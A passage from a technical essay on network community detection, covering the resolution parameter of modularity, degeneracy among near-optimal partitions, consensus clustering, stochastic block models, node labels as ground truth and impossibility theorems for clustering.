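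Several researchers have changed the score instead. Chen, Kuzmin and Szymanski (2015), in *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants*, favour modularity density, which they say avoids both merging and splitting communities. It did best in their comparison, though the two other methods both maximised ordinary Q. Traag, Aldecoa and Delvenne (2015), in *Detecting communities using asymptotical surprise*, study surprise, a score based on how unlikely it is that so many edges would fall inside the groups by chance. They find that the resolution limit barely affects it, but that it may produce too many modules, whereas Q may produce too few.

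In one of their examples, a circular street like the one described earlier, a version of modularity is highest when the street is divided into only a few arcs, while surprise is highest with many more.

### Choosing a value

The two broad approaches to choosing γ are to try many values and look for a partition that persists across a wide range of them, and to calculate γ from a statistical model of the network.

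For any fixed partition, Q(γ) is the observed share of edges within communities minus γ times the share expected by chance, so its graph against γ is a straight line. If we draw these lines for all partitions of one graph, the best partition at each γ is the one with the highest line. Two distinct lines cross at most once, so a partition that is best at two values of γ is also best everywhere in between.

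*Post-processing partitions to identify domains of modularity optimization* (2017) turns this into a method called CHAMP. It takes the partitions a search has produced, discards those that never have the highest modularity at any γ, and gives the range of γ over which each remaining partition does. The paper also describes a more laborious alternative, running the search on randomised networks at each γ and looking for values where the real network's score stands out most.

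A wide range of γ, or plateau, is some evidence that a partition is more than an artefact of the chosen value. The clique ring keeps its 30 modules while γ increases by a factor of about 23. On the plain ring of 100 nodes, the ten arcs are best only for γ from about 0.89 to 1.11, above which eleven arcs score higher. The width of the plateau distinguishes these two networks better than Q does, since the plain ring's Q of 0.8 looks fairly high.

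Traag, Krings and Van Dooren (2013), in *Significant Scales in Community Structure*, develop the idea for a related score, the constant Potts model. It has no null model and requires each module to contain more than γ times the number of possible edges, so γ is a density. If a partition is best from γ₁ to γ₂, its modules have a density of at least γ₂ inside and at most γ₁ between them. A wide plateau means well-separated modules by definition. The three authors note the irony of having to search for a good resolution when modularity was originally meant to choose the level at which to stop splitting a network.

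In their tests on artificial networks of 1,000 nodes, the plateaus matched the modules they had built in, and repeated runs of the algorithm within a plateau gave almost identical partitions. One network, which had ten modules of 100 nodes, each made up of five smaller modules of 20 nodes, produced two plateaus. Ten and fifty are both correct counts of this network's modules, so reporting only one would be misleading. When they made the smaller modules much less distinct, the two plateaus became one.

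Plateaus can mislead in other ways. In the second of Xiang and Hu's rings, the partition into 12 modules is best for γ from about 0.1 to about 6, and the partition into 300 modules is best from about 14 to nearly 450. The second plateau is far wider on a linear scale, but the first is wider on a logarithmic scale. Neither plateau gives the correct 18 modules, and a researcher who relied on plateaus would have no warning of this.

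People also often look for a range over which the *number* of modules stays constant, a weaker condition than a constant partition. *Automatic detection of multilevel communities* (2022) warns that such a plateau may not represent a single community structure, and that small plateaus sometimes arise by chance. A careful study would therefore also show that the modules keep the same members.

The second approach comes from Newman's *Equivalence between modularity optimization and maximum likelihood methods for community detection* (2016). He uses a degree-corrected stochastic block model, a model of random networks in which the probability of an edge depends only on the groups and degrees of the two nodes it connects. In the simplest case, edges inside groups are ω_in times as common as the null model of Q predicts, and edges between groups are ω_out times as common. Newman then looks for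 the groups that make the observed network most probable.

Moving a pair of nodes into the same group changes the logarithm of that probability in two ways. Every actual edge between them adds ln ω_in − ln ω_out, and every expected edge subtracts ω_in − ω_out. So finding the most probable groups means maximising the actual edges inside groups minus a constant times the expected ones, which is exactly what maximising Q(γ) does. The constant is

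γ = (ω_in − ω_out) / (ln ω_in − ln ω_out).

Newman concludes that γ = 1 is not the correct value in most cases. The clique ring supports this. The null model predicts 11 edges inside the 30 cliques, but there are 300, so ω_in is about 27. It predicts 319 edges between cliques, but there are 30, so ω_out is about 0.09. With these values, the formula gives a γ of about 4.8, well within the range that recovers the cliques.

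This method is circular, because we needed the cliques to calculate the rates. One way round this is to alternate between finding the best partition and recalculating γ from its rates. Starting with γ = 1 gives the 15 pairs. Their rates give a γ of 2.5, at which the best partition is the 30 cliques. The cliques' rates give a γ of 4.8, and the process stops because the best partition is still the 30 cliques. *On community structure in complex networks* (2019) notes that recalculating γ repeatedly can take too much computation to be practical on large networks. It describes an alternative that raises γ step by step within smaller and smaller parts of the network, which at least allows different parts to have different values.

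Using a single γ from the formula relies on the strong assumption that all the modules in a network have the same two rates. Newman states that maximising Q is not guaranteed to work when the rates vary between modules, and allows that a network with modules of many sizes may have no single correct γ. In the second of the rings with unequal cliques, the large cliques have about six times as many internal edges as the null model predicts and the small ones about 400 times as many, so no single ω_in describes both. The number of modules obtained with Newman's γ therefore depends on the assumption that they all have the same rates.

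*Statistical inference of assortative community structures* (2024) argues that the equivalence is in general inconsistent with maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses both the groups and the rates that make the data most probable. Newman's derivation fixes the rates at known values, but in practice nobody knows them. The paper adds that even if the equivalence held, it would not prevent overfitting, that is, finding groups in noise.

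The formula does little to prevent finding groups where there are none, as the plain ring shows. Alternating between the two steps takes the ring from ten arcs to 14 and then to 17, where it settles with a γ of about 3.2. The procedure never indicates that the ring has no modules.

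## Many different partitions with nearly the same score

Even at a fixed γ, many partitions may score almost as high as the best one, a situation called degeneracy. *Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy* (Grassetti and Mastrandrea, 2026) defines these near-optimal partitions as all those whose scores lie within some tolerance ε of the maximum, so their number depends on ε. Degeneracy is harmful mainly when the near-optimal partitions are very different from each other. Good and colleagues argue that they often are, and that the problem is worst in the networks with the clearest modules.

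### Cheap mergers

In a network of k modules with equal total degrees and few edges between them, the merging rule implies that combining two modules raises the chance share by 2/k². Any edges between the two raise the observed share, so merging them lowers modularity by at most 2/k². This limit is 0.005 for 20 modules and 0.0002 for 100.

As the number of modules k grows, merging two of them lowers modularity less, and there are more possible mergers. Good and colleagues' lower bound on the number of partitions comes from modules in a string, with one edge between each module and the next. We can cut or keep each of the k − 1 edges, which gives 2^(k−1) partitions, or 524,288 for 20 modules. The upper bound comes from a network in which every module has edges to every other. Any grouping of the modules then makes sense, so the number of partitions is the kth Bell number, which was 115,975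 for the office of ten people and is about 5 × 10¹³ for 20 modules.

These numbers count the ways to combine whole modules, but not all of the resulting partitions are near-optimal, because the losses add up. When k = 20, each pair of modules placed in the same group lowers the score by up to 0.005. Joining the 20 modules into ten pairs lowers it by at most 0.05, but joining all of them lowers it by up to 0.95, which is the whole score. On the string, 10,946 of the 524,288 partitions have no group larger than a pair and therefore lose at most 0.05. The average loss over all 524,288 is at most 0.09, roughly a tenth of the highest score such a network can have. The string therefore has thousands of good alternatives under a strict tolerance and hundreds of thousands under a loose one.

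Good and colleagues also count the partitions that score within 10% of the maximum for the ring of five-node cliques. The partition into separate cliques is always one of them, because its score is at least 10/11 of the maximum. If the best partition has groups of ℓ cliques, we can split those groups at any of the edges that link their cliques, and every result scores at least as high as the separate cliques. This gives at least 2^(k(1−1/ℓ)) such partitions. For the ring of 1,000 cliques, where ℓ is 10, that is at least 2⁹⁰⁰, a number with 271 digits.

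For the ring of 30 cliques, ℓ is 2 and the formula gives 32,768 partitions, far fewer than the true number. About 1.86 million partitions leave some cliques single and pair the others with a neighbour, and all of them score between 0.876 and 0.888, within 1.4% of the maximum. For rings of fewer than 22 cliques, ℓ is 1 and the formula guarantees only one partition, so it is uninformative for small networks.

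Massen and Doye had earlier found that, in networks with modules, scores peak strongly around the best partition. Good and colleagues reply that the peak is strong only relative to the total number of partitions. A network of 20 five-node cliques has about 5 × 10¹¹⁵ partitions, so even 5 × 10¹³ good ones are a negligible share. A random partition would almost certainly score badly, but a search algorithm moves from poor partitions to better ones. The large number of good partitions also explains why very different heuristics all find high scores, even though maximizing modularity is computationally hard, and yet return different partitions of the same network.

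A higher γ reduces degeneracy somewhat, but for any fixed γ many networks are severely degenerate. Dense weighted networks tend to be more degenerate because their modules can combine in more ways. The altered clique ring, in which weak edges connect every clique to every other, has no resolution limit but far more near-optimal partitions than the ordinary ring.

### Modules within modules

Hierarchical networks, whose modules contain smaller modules, allow even cheaper changes. Suppose that the best partition contains the modules {a, b} and {c, d}, where each letter is a submodule. Swapping partners gives {a, c} and {b, d}. If all four submodules have the same total degree, the chance share stays the same, and the change in Q is

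ΔQ = [(e_ac + e_bd) − (e_ab + e_cd)] / L,

where e_ac is the number of edges between a and c, and so on. The cost depends only on the difference between two sets of connections. That difference is small when the two modules are close relatives in the hierarchy, since their submodules then have almost as many edges to each other as to their partners.

Good and colleagues built a model of such networks from a tree that branches in two eight times and ends in 256 nodes. The lower the point at which two nodes' branches meet, the more likely an edge between them. Cutting the tree at depth d gives 2^d modules with an average score of about 1 − d/8 − 2^(−d):

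| Modules | Nodes in each | Average Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.4375 |

The partitions into four and eight modules tie. Any one of the four modules can also split while the others stay whole without changing the average score, so partitions with four, five, six, seven and eight modules all score 0.5 on average. In a particular network drawn from this model, random variation in the edges would break the tie, and chance would determine which number of modules scored highest.

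Good and colleagues drew 100 networks from the model and sampled nearly 1,200 partitions. Almost all of the high-scoring ones mixed submodules from different levels, and they often failed to separate distinct branches of the tree.

The resolution limit can create the same difficulty in a network with no hierarchy. Once pairs of cliques give a higher Q than single cliques, each pair is a module with two submodules, and the cliques can be paired differently with little change in Q.

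### How to measure the agreement between two partitions

To decide whether near-optimal partitions really differ, we need a measure of their agreement. Good and colleagues use the variation of information, a distance that is 0 when the partitions are identical:

VI = −(1/n) Σ n_ij log( n_ij² / (n_i n_j) ).

Here n is the number of nodes, n_i is the size of module i in one partition, n_j is the size of module j in the other, and n_ij is the number of nodes that the two modules share. The sum runs over all pairs of modules that overlap.

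In the office, the distance between the three groups ABC, DEF and GHIJ and the two groups ABCDEF and GHIJ is 0.6 bits, with logarithms to base 2. A person's group among the three determines their group among the two. In the other direction, it takes one yes-or-no question to find which trio each of the six people in ABCDEF belongs to, and none for the four people in GHIJ, so the average is 0.6 questions per person.

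Under the variation of information, mergers and splits are bigger changes than the movement of a few nodes. If two equal modules swap halves, as in the hierarchical example, the distance is four times as large as when one of them splits in half. The measure's maximum is log n, so its values for networks of different sizes are not comparable.

The adjusted Rand index is a measure of similarity. It looks at pairs of nodes and asks whether both partitions put them together:

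ARI = (z − bc/M) / ( (b + c)/2 − bc/M ).

M is the number of node pairs, b and c are the numbers of pairs that each partition puts in the same group, and z is the number that both put in the same group. The term bc/M is the value of z expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical partitions, about 0 for unrelated ones and negative for partitions that agree less than expected by chance. In the office, b = 12, c = 21, z = 12 and M = 45, so the index is 0.59.

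Grassetti and Mastrandrea prefer the adjusted Rand index because it has this baseline, whereas the variation of information has no fixed value for unrelated partitions. But an index of 0.59 looks low for two partitions that differ by a single merger. Neither measure shows whether two partitions contradict each other or differ only in their level of detail.

### The metabolism of a bacterium

Good and colleagues tested their argument on the metabolic networks of three bacteria. The main example is *Treponema pallidum*, which causes syphilis. The largest connected part of its network has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges.

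They sampled 1,199 partitions by simulated annealing. Each run began with a random partition and proposed changes, such as moving a node, merging two groups or splitting a group where it had the fewest edges. As the run went on, the algorithm became less likely to accept changes that lowered the score. A quarter of the runs continued until no change would raise the score, and the rest stopped at a random step. Taking only one partition from each run kept the samples fairly independent. When they plotted similar partitions close together, the high-scoring ones formed a broad, rugged plateau with no clear peak.

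The partitions disagreed mostly about their largest modules. Good and colleagues kept the largest few modules of each locally best partition, merged all the others into one group, and measured the average variation of information again. With the nine largest modules kept, the average fell by only 0.05%. It did not fall below half its original value until they kept only the two largest. Results for the other two bacteria were similar.

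In random graphs with the same degrees, the distance between partitions fell by 13% when only the nine largest modules remained. Large modules therefore accounted for a larger share of the disagreement between partitions in the real network than in the random graphs, which have no real modules. This is good evidence that the disagreement isn't confined to small modules. But a comparison of shares doesn't by itself show how far apart the partitions were, and the variation of information gives more weight to large modules because they contain more nodes.

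For some purposes a summary of the modules matters more than the exact modules, so Good and colleagues also measured mean module density. This is the number of edges inside a module divided by its number of nodes, averaged over the modules. They compared the annealing partitions with several hundred from repeated runs of the Louvain algorithm. Averaged across partitions, the density was similar for annealing (1.42) and Louvain (1.52), but the standard deviation was 0.223 for annealing and 0.095 for Louvain. Module sizes also varied much more among the annealing partitions.

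Someone who ran only Louvain would therefore have underestimated the spread by more than half. Researchers often rerun one algorithm and treat agreement between runs as a sign that the modules are real, but the agreement may come from the way that algorithm searches. There was very little overlap between the high-scoring partitions found by Louvain and those found by annealing, or even between those found by annealing with two different sets of moves. A deterministic algorithm always returns the same partition, so it hides the problem completely.

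Riolo and Newman (2019), in *Consistency of community structure in complex networks*, interpret such results more optimistically. They accept that good partitions vary a great deal but argue that they are mostly different arrangements of the same "building blocks", groups of nodes that nearly always stay together. They sampled partitions in proportion to their probability under a stochastic block model, rather than by Q, and looked for the blocks that carried the most information about the sampled partitions.

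On a ring of 20 five-node cliques, the most probable partition had five modules, but the blocks were exactly the 20 cliques. The network of characters in *Les Misérables* had eight blocks. Riolo and Newman compared these blocks with four of the best partitions, and the blocks accounted for all but at most seven characters in each. A friendship network from an American school had nine blocks.

Riolo and Newman's argument is convincing for these networks, but it doesn't settle how many modules each one has. They say that the blocks are in most cases not communities, so "eight blocks" is not a count of modules. The argument also may not apply to all networks. In *Analyzing Modularity Maximization in Approximation, Heuristic, and Graph Neural Network Algorithms*, Aref and Mostajabdaveh (2023) found that the partitions different algorithms produced for a network of Facebook friends would require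 tiny blocks, some of them single nodes. With blocks that small, arranging them is most of the work of finding the modules.

### How often a search finds the best partition

Good and colleagues did not know the true maximum modularity of their metabolic networks. In *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition*, Aref, Mostajabdaveh and Chheda (2023) used integer programming to find the best partitions of 60 real networks and 20 random graphs. This method is exact but feasible only for fairly small networks, and none of these had more than 2,812 edges. Aref and colleagues then ran eight heuristics on the same networks.

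On average, the heuristics found a best partition for 19.4% of the networks. Louvain succeeded on 18.7%, Leiden on 36.2% and Combo, the most successful, on 55%. The average includes some weak methods, one of which never succeeded and returned negative scores on 45 networks.

The rates depend heavily on the test networks. Aref and Mostajabdaveh repeated the test on 104 networks, replacing the random graphs with 50 artificial networks that had modules. The average heuristic then succeeded on 43.9% and Combo on 90.4%. The networks in both sets are small, and a heuristic is unlikely to do better on a connectome with millions of edges.

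Missing the maximum would matter little if the partitions were similar to the best one. Aref and colleagues measured the similarity with adjusted mutual information, which, like the adjusted Rand index, is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement. On most networks, the proportional drop in similarity from 1 was larger than the proportional drop in score from its maximum. They call the near-optimal partitions "disproportionately dissimilar" to the best one, but I would not rely on "disproportionately", because a 3% loss in Q and a 0.03 loss in similarity are not in the same units. It is more useful to know that some partitions with over 95% of the maximum score were very different from any best partition. The larger study found the same with two other measures of similarity.

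Running a heuristic many times and keeping the highest score helps only up to a point. A simple search gets stuck at metastable states, which are partitions that no small change can improve. *Counting the number of metastable states in the modularity landscape* (2018) argues that if their number grows exponentially with the size of the network, reaching the maximum by repeated searches is practically impossible.

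Some evidence also suggests that repeated runs miss good partitions. Morea (2026), in *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection*, ran Louvain until new partitions became rare, fixed the nodes that consistently stayed together, and listed the possible placements of the rest. On a noisy ring of 50 cliques and a real network of research collaborations, this method found many more top partitions, including some that scored higher than any Louvain had found.

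### A theorem about sparse networks

*Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (Hossain and Sarıyüce, 2026) gives a theorem that does not assume a network has modules. The paper is about GraphRAG, which groups the entities in a collection of documents so that a language model can summarise each group. The theorem applies when, as networks grow, the average degree stays bounded and a constant share of the nodes have degree at most some fixed number d. If s is the number of these low-degree nodes and n is the total number of nodes, at least 2^(s/(d+1)) partitions have modularity within order 1/n of the maximum.

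The proof uses the fact that moving a node with at most d edges changes Q by at most about 2d/L. There are at least s/(d+1) low-degree nodes with no edges between them. Each can stay in its module or move to another, and these two choices per node give the exponential number of partitions.

Each of these moves can lower Q by an amount of order 1/n, but the number of moves is proportional to n, so the proof bounds the total loss only by a constant. For an average degree of 2 and d = 2, this constant is about 1.44. The whole range of Q, from −0.5 to 1, is only 1.5, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

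The theorem is false as stated. A star with one hub and 10,000 leaves, each joined only to the hub, is a counterexample. Its best partition is a single group, with a score of 0. Removing t leaves from the hub's group lowers the score by at least t²/(4L²), so a partition within the theorem's smallest tolerance, about 0.0002, can have at most 282 leaves outside that group. There are fewer than 2^3,500 such partitions, but by the theorem there should be 2^5,000.

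The same proof does support a weaker claim, that large sparse networks have exponentially many partitions with modularity within any fixed tolerance of the maximum. If we move a small enough fraction of the low-degree nodes, modularity falls by less than the tolerance, and the number of ways to choose those nodes is still exponential in n. But these partitions may differ only in where they put a small fraction of poorly connected nodes, so their number doesn't measure how different they are.

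Hossain and Sarıyüce's experiment suggests moderate differences between partitions. They ran Leiden ten times with different random seeds on each of three networks, and the average adjusted Rand index was 0.94. On the network from a podcast collection, the number of modules varied only from 2,550 to 2,584, but the largest module had from 780 to 1,069 nodes.

### Exact ties, near-ties and differences of scale

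A network can lack a unique best partition in three ways, which have different consequences for a count of modules.

In an exact tie, two or more partitions share the highest score. The plain ring is an extreme case, with ten equally good sets of arcs. Two of those sets whose cuts lie five nodes apart have an adjusted Rand index of only 0.39. Real networks rarely behave like this. Aref and colleagues found a unique best partition for 89% of their 80 networks, and most of the ties were trivial. For example, one protein network had four best partitions, each with 29 modules, that differed only in where they placed two proteins.

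The exception was a network of neighbouring US states. It had two best partitions with a similarity of only 0.34, because one merged five modules of the other into a single module. Raising γ slightly breaks the tie in favour of the partition with more modules, and lowering it slightly favours the other.

The precision of the data can also affect whether partitions tie exactly. When Morea rounded the weights of the collaboration network to two decimal places instead of three, many partitions with slightly different scores became exactly tied. If the third decimal is only measurement noise, that noise determined which partition scored highest.

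Partitions with nearly the same score at one scale have about the same number of modules but different members. Sometimes only a few boundary nodes move between modules, and a researcher can report the stable core and list the doubtful nodes. The problem is more serious when submodules are paired differently, because half of each module's members change while the number and sizes of the modules stay the same. A researcher could therefore find seven modules in every good partition of a brain network without finding the same seven, so a stable count is not evidence that the modules are stable.

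Differences of scale occur when near-optimal partitions have different numbers of modules, as in the hierarchical model with four to eight. These differences are the most damaging when the goal is to count modules. In the Facebook network that Aref and colleagues studied, the best partition had 28 modules and a score of 0.7157714, while the Combo algorithm found one with 13 modules and a score of 0.7157709. The two had a similarity of 0.949, which suggests that the extra modules are mostly very small. Even so, the estimated number of friend groups would be 28 or 13, depending on which partition was used.

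Aref and colleagues take the rarity of exact ties as evidence against the view that modularity leads to many competing partitions, and they attribute the competition to heuristics that fail to reach the maximum. An exact method does usually give one answer, and poor searches do cause some of the variation in published results. But the uniqueness of the maximum is a weak reason to prefer 28 modules when the margin is 0.0000005. The network has at most 2,812 edges, so adding one friendship between two people whom only one of the partitions puts in the same module would change the margin by roughly 0.0004, several hundred times its current size.

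## Consensus methods, statistical models and the question of a correct partition

When repeated searches return different good partitions, researchers usually either combine the partitions into one or replace the modularity score with a statistical model that gives every partition a probability. Both approaches often produce a stable answer, sometimes even for a network with no modules.

### Combining many partitions

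Consensus clustering looks for what many partitions have in common. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2012), in *Consensus clustering in complex networks*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Run an algorithm many times on the network. About 50 runs were enough in their tests.
2. For each pair of nodes, record the share of runs that put them in the same group.
3. Set every share below a chosen threshold to zero.
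4. Treat the table of shares as a new weighted network and run the same algorithm on it many times.
5. If all the new partitions are identical, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Consensus clustering can compensate for a flaw in modularity. On the ring of 30 cliques, two ways of pairing neighbouring cliques tie for the highest Q. If a search returns each pairing half the time, nodes in the same clique are grouped together in every run, and nodes in neighbouring cliques in half of them. Applying a threshold of 0.6 to these frequencies removes every connection between cliques, so the procedure returns the 30 separate cliques, although no single run did.

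The threshold is essential here. If we keep the shares of one half, the new network joins neighbouring cliques much more strongly than the original did, and its highest-scoring partition has seven groups of four or five cliques, which is worse than the pairs. Lancichinetti and Fortunato found that the best threshold depended on the algorithm. It was low for Louvain and between 0.5 and 0.7 for simulated annealing. They could check this because they had built the modules into their test networks, but nobody can check the threshold this way on a real network, where the modules are not known in advance.

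In their tests on artificial networks of 1,000 and 5,000 nodes, the consensus was closer to the built-in modules than the individual runs were, for all four algorithms with much room to improve. It was also more stable. On a network from the worm *C. elegans*, consensus partitions from separate batches of runs agreed with each other better than the best partitions from those batches did, for five of six algorithms. (The paper calls this the worm's neural network, but it has 453 nodes and the worm has only 302 neurons. It is probably the worm's metabolic network, a common test case of that size.)

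Lancichinetti and Fortunato point out that a partition that puts everything in one group would be perfectly stable, so they also checked that the consensus resembled the partitions that went into it. When only a small share of runs put two nodes in the same group, they treat this as noise caused by a node near the boundary between two real groups. This assumes that there is one underlying partition and that the runs depart from it by accident. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020), a review of methods for brain networks, names this assumption as a limitation and adds that some nodes may have no clear group.

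The plain ring of 100 nodes violates the assumption completely. Across its ten best partitions, neighbours are grouped together in nine, nodes two steps apart in eight, and so on down to one for nodes nine steps apart. These shares are the same all the way round the ring, so they show no boundary. If the procedure still ends with ten arcs, chance imbalances in the sample of runs determined where the cuts fell.

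The consensus also depends on which runs are combined, since repeated runs of one algorithm miss many good partitions. *Parallel Algorithms for Median Consensus Clustering in Complex Networks* (2024) reports that on artificial networks of 5,000 nodes, a consensus of several different algorithms was more accurate than a consensus of Louvain runs alone.

Peixoto (2021), in *Revealing Consensus and Dissensus between Network Partitions*, tested three consensus methods on partitions with no common structure, which he made by repeatedly assigning 100 nodes to four groups at random. One method returned a single group, another returned four, and the third returned more groups as the number of partitions increased. Someone who saw only one of these results could not tell that the partitions were random.

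### Groups as a statistical hypothesis

In a stochastic block model, the groups are a hypothesis about how the network arose. Unlike Newman's formula for γ, full inference includes a penalty for the connection rates, the groups and the number of groups, so there is no γ to choose.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a partition given the network is proportional to the partition's prior probability times the probability of the network given the partition. The negative base-2 logarithm of this product is the description length, which is the number of bits needed to encode the groups plus the number needed to encode the network once the groups are known. Adding groups increases the first number and usually reduces the second, and the most probable partition has the smallest total.

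Consider a message that states how many groups there are, their sizes, who belongs to each, and how many edges run inside each group and between each pair of groups. It then lists the edges themselves. For two of the rings, the lengths in bits are:

| Network | Partition | Groups and edge counts | Edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ring of 100 nodes | one group | 19 | 701 | 720 |
| Plain ring of 100 nodes | ten arcs | 506 | 364 | 870 |
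| Ring of 30 cliques | one group | 21 | 2,140 | 2,161 |
| Ring of 30 cliques | 15 pairs | 1,001 | 726 | 1,727 |
| Ring of 30 cliques | 30 cliques | 1,561 | 139 | 1,700 |

Dividing the network into the ten arcs gives a Q of 0.8, but makes the description 150 bits longer than using no groups. Using the 30 cliques as groups makes the description about 26 bits shorter than using pairs of cliques. Each extra bit halves a partition's probability, so under the model the cliques are nearly 90 million times as probable as either pairing.

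That result depends on how the edge counts are encoded. The encoding above treats every way of distributing the 330 edges as equally likely. If each count is instead encoded separately, as any number from zero to the maximum possible, the partition into 30 cliques takes 3,063 bits and the partition into 15 pairs of cliques takes 2,125. The first takes more because its 30 groups form 435 pairs, and each pair needs its own count, though nearly all the counts are zero.

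Peixoto attributes some published failures to models that penalise large numbers of groups too heavily or allow several edges between the same two nodes. For example, Riolo and Newman's most probable partition of 20 cliques had only five modules, but a model without these faults recovers the cliques. Peixoto can also compare models by the probability each gives the network, summed over all partitions. On all ten real networks he tried, a model that allows at most one edge between two nodes did better than one that allows several.

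Block models find groups of nodes that connect to the rest of the network in similar ways. These groups need not be modules, since one might consist of a few hubs, or of nodes that connect only to nodes outside the group. A researcher who wants to count modules therefore has to restrict the model to groups that are densely connected internally, as *Statistical inference of assortative community structures* does.

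Peixoto also argues against purely descriptive methods, including modularity maximisation, in the later *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection in networks*. A descriptive method divides a network according to some criterion for a good division, without modelling how the network formed. Peixoto's test is to imagine learning that someone had placed the edges at random. If that would undermine the conclusion, a descriptive method is unsuitable. Random edges would not matter to an engineer who wants to spread components over several circuit boards with as few wires as possible between them, but they should matter to a neuroscientist who interprets modules as parts of the brain.

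I think this is right about brains, but it doesn't make block models the best choice for every task. Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Different approaches to community detection* that people look for communities for different reasons, and that ranking algorithms on one kind of test network hides these differences.

### Several answers at once

A block model gives every partition a probability, so a researcher can sample partitions according to their probabilities and see whether they agree. Peixoto sampled 100,000 partitions for each network. His method first matches up the group labels, because "group 1" in one partition may be "group 3" in another. It then sorts the partitions into clusters, which he calls modes, and infers the number of modes from the partitions. Each mode is a consensus among some of the partitions, and its probability is its share of the sample.

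One of Peixoto's examples is a network of books about American politics, with edges between books that the same customers bought. It has 11 modes, and the largest holds only 23% of the probability. The single most probable partition has three groups (liberal, neutral and conservative), but it belongs to the third-largest mode, which holds 13%. The two larger modes have four groups, with either the liberal or the neutral books split in two, and the fourth mode has five, with both split. One consensus method combined pieces of different modes into a partition with a very low probability, which Peixoto calls a "Frankenstein's monster".

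The modes found for the karate club network depend heavily on the statistical model. With the version that allows several edges between the same two nodes, the network has 30 modes. The most probable has no groups, and the famous split into two factions ranks ninth. With the better version there are nine modes. The most probable divides one of the factions further, and the two-faction split ranks second.

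If a block model generated a network and the groups are distinct enough to detect, there should be a single mode centred on the true partition, so several modes suggest that the model fits imperfectly. A single mode does not show that the model fits well, because it can come from a model too crude to reveal the alternatives. For a network of American college football games, the worse model gives one clear answer with ten groups, while the better one gives seven modes. The political books network still has 11 modes under the better model, and Peixoto suspects that no strict division into groups fully captures its structure.

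*Representative community divisions of networks* (2021) describes a related method that reports one typical partition for each cluster of partitions. Peixoto's method instead gives each node a probability of belonging to each group, which is harder to read but shows which nodes have uncertain membership.

### Labels as ground truth

Artificial networks can be built with a known partition, so we can check whether an algorithm finds it. For real networks, researchers often use labels on the nodes instead, such as a person's department or a gene's function, and call them the ground truth. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) argues that a mismatch between labels and detected groups has four possible explanations: the labels may be unrelated to the edges, the labels and the groups may reflect different aspects of the network,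 the network may have no detectable groups, or the algorithm may have performed badly. Most studies assume the last.

The karate club's faction labels illustrate the difficulty. Person 9 supported the president but joined the instructor's faction because he was two weeks from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice. Most algorithms put him in the president's group, where he had more ties, which counts as an error against the faction labels.

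The best fit of the basic block model is also a completely different division of the club, into leaders and followers. The best fit of a degree-corrected version is close to the factions, so that version scores better against the faction labels. But if Wayne Zachary, the anthropologist who studied the club, had recorded only who its four officers were, the basic model might have scored better on the same network.

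Peel and colleagues then analysed three networks among the 71 lawyers at a firm, based on friendship, shared cases and advice. To test whether a label mattered, they shuffled it among the lawyers and checked how often the shuffled labels described the network as well as the real ones. Seniority, office and type of practice all passed this test on all three networks, so calling any one of them the ground truth would be arbitrary. The same may apply to a brain region, which has a location, a cell type and perhaps several functions.

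Labels can also match detected groups poorly in general. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014) compared the two on a collection of datasets in *Community detection in networks*, and the results led them to question whether algorithms that use only the edges can reveal hidden features of the nodes.

Peel and colleagues prove that no network has a unique true partition if we don't know how it arose. Their proof gives two processes that could produce any network. In the first, all nodes are in one group and chance places the edges. In the second, each node is its own group and the process specifies exactly which groups are joined.

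The theorem is correct but weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that both explanations be possible, not that they be equally plausible. For the ring of 30 cliques, specifying exactly which nodes are joined takes about 2,140 bits, and the second explanation only moves this information from the edges to the model. Describing the network with 30 groups takes 1,700 bits in total. Evidence can therefore strongly favour one partition over another, but only given assumptions about what kinds of process are likely.

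### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peel and colleagues' second result is a no-free-lunch theorem, based on David Wolpert's earlier theorem for machine learning. It states that all community detection methods have the same average accuracy over all possible problems. A problem is a network with its true partition, and accuracy is measured by adjusted mutual information, the similarity measure that Aref and colleagues used.

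The average gives every problem equal weight, so for any given network, every partition of the nodes is equally likely to be the true one. In the office of ten people, the true groups are as likely to be A with H and B with I as they are to be ABC, DEF and GHIJ. The edges carry no information about the groups, so an algorithm that ignored them and always returned the same partition would do as well as any other.

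The original no free lunch theorem for community detection has a small error because adjusted mutual information subtracts the agreement expected by chance only over partitions with the same group sizes. An algorithm that always answers "one group" or "every node alone" therefore beats the average by one divided by the number of partitions, which is 0.2 for three nodes and less than 0.00001 for ten. McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019), in *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*, subtract the average over all partitions instead. They claim an exact theorem that also covers other tasks that divide a set into groups.

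Their proof also contains an error. It fixes the true partition and shows that the scores of all possible answers add up to zero, but the theorem requires that the scores over all possible truths add up to the same total for every answer. With their score, this fails even for three nodes, where always answering "every node alone" averages 0.44 and always answering "one group" averages −0.49. The proof is easy to repair. If the score instead subtracts the average over all possible truths, with the answer held fixed, every answer averages exactly zero.

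Neither version makes all methods equal on real networks, because real networks are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. People in the same group usually talk to each other more, so a method that assumes this will beat one that assumes the opposite. Peel and colleagues agree that a method can outperform others on a restricted set of problems while doing worse elsewhere, but they add that this offers little practical help unless we know which problems we face.

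Researchers can compare community detection methods without knowing a true partition. They can delete some edges from a network, detect groups in what remains and measure how well the groups predict the missing edges. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) used this kind of test to compare 16 methods on several hundred real networks, and their accuracy varied widely. This is good evidence that some methods describe real networks better than others, but more than one partition of a network may predict its edges well.

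### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Jon Kleinberg's *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) does not involve averages. It considers rules that take the distances between points and return one partition, and asks for three properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the partition.
- Richness: every partition is the result for some set of distances.
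- Consistency: moving points in the same group closer together, and points in different groups further apart, doesn't change the partition.

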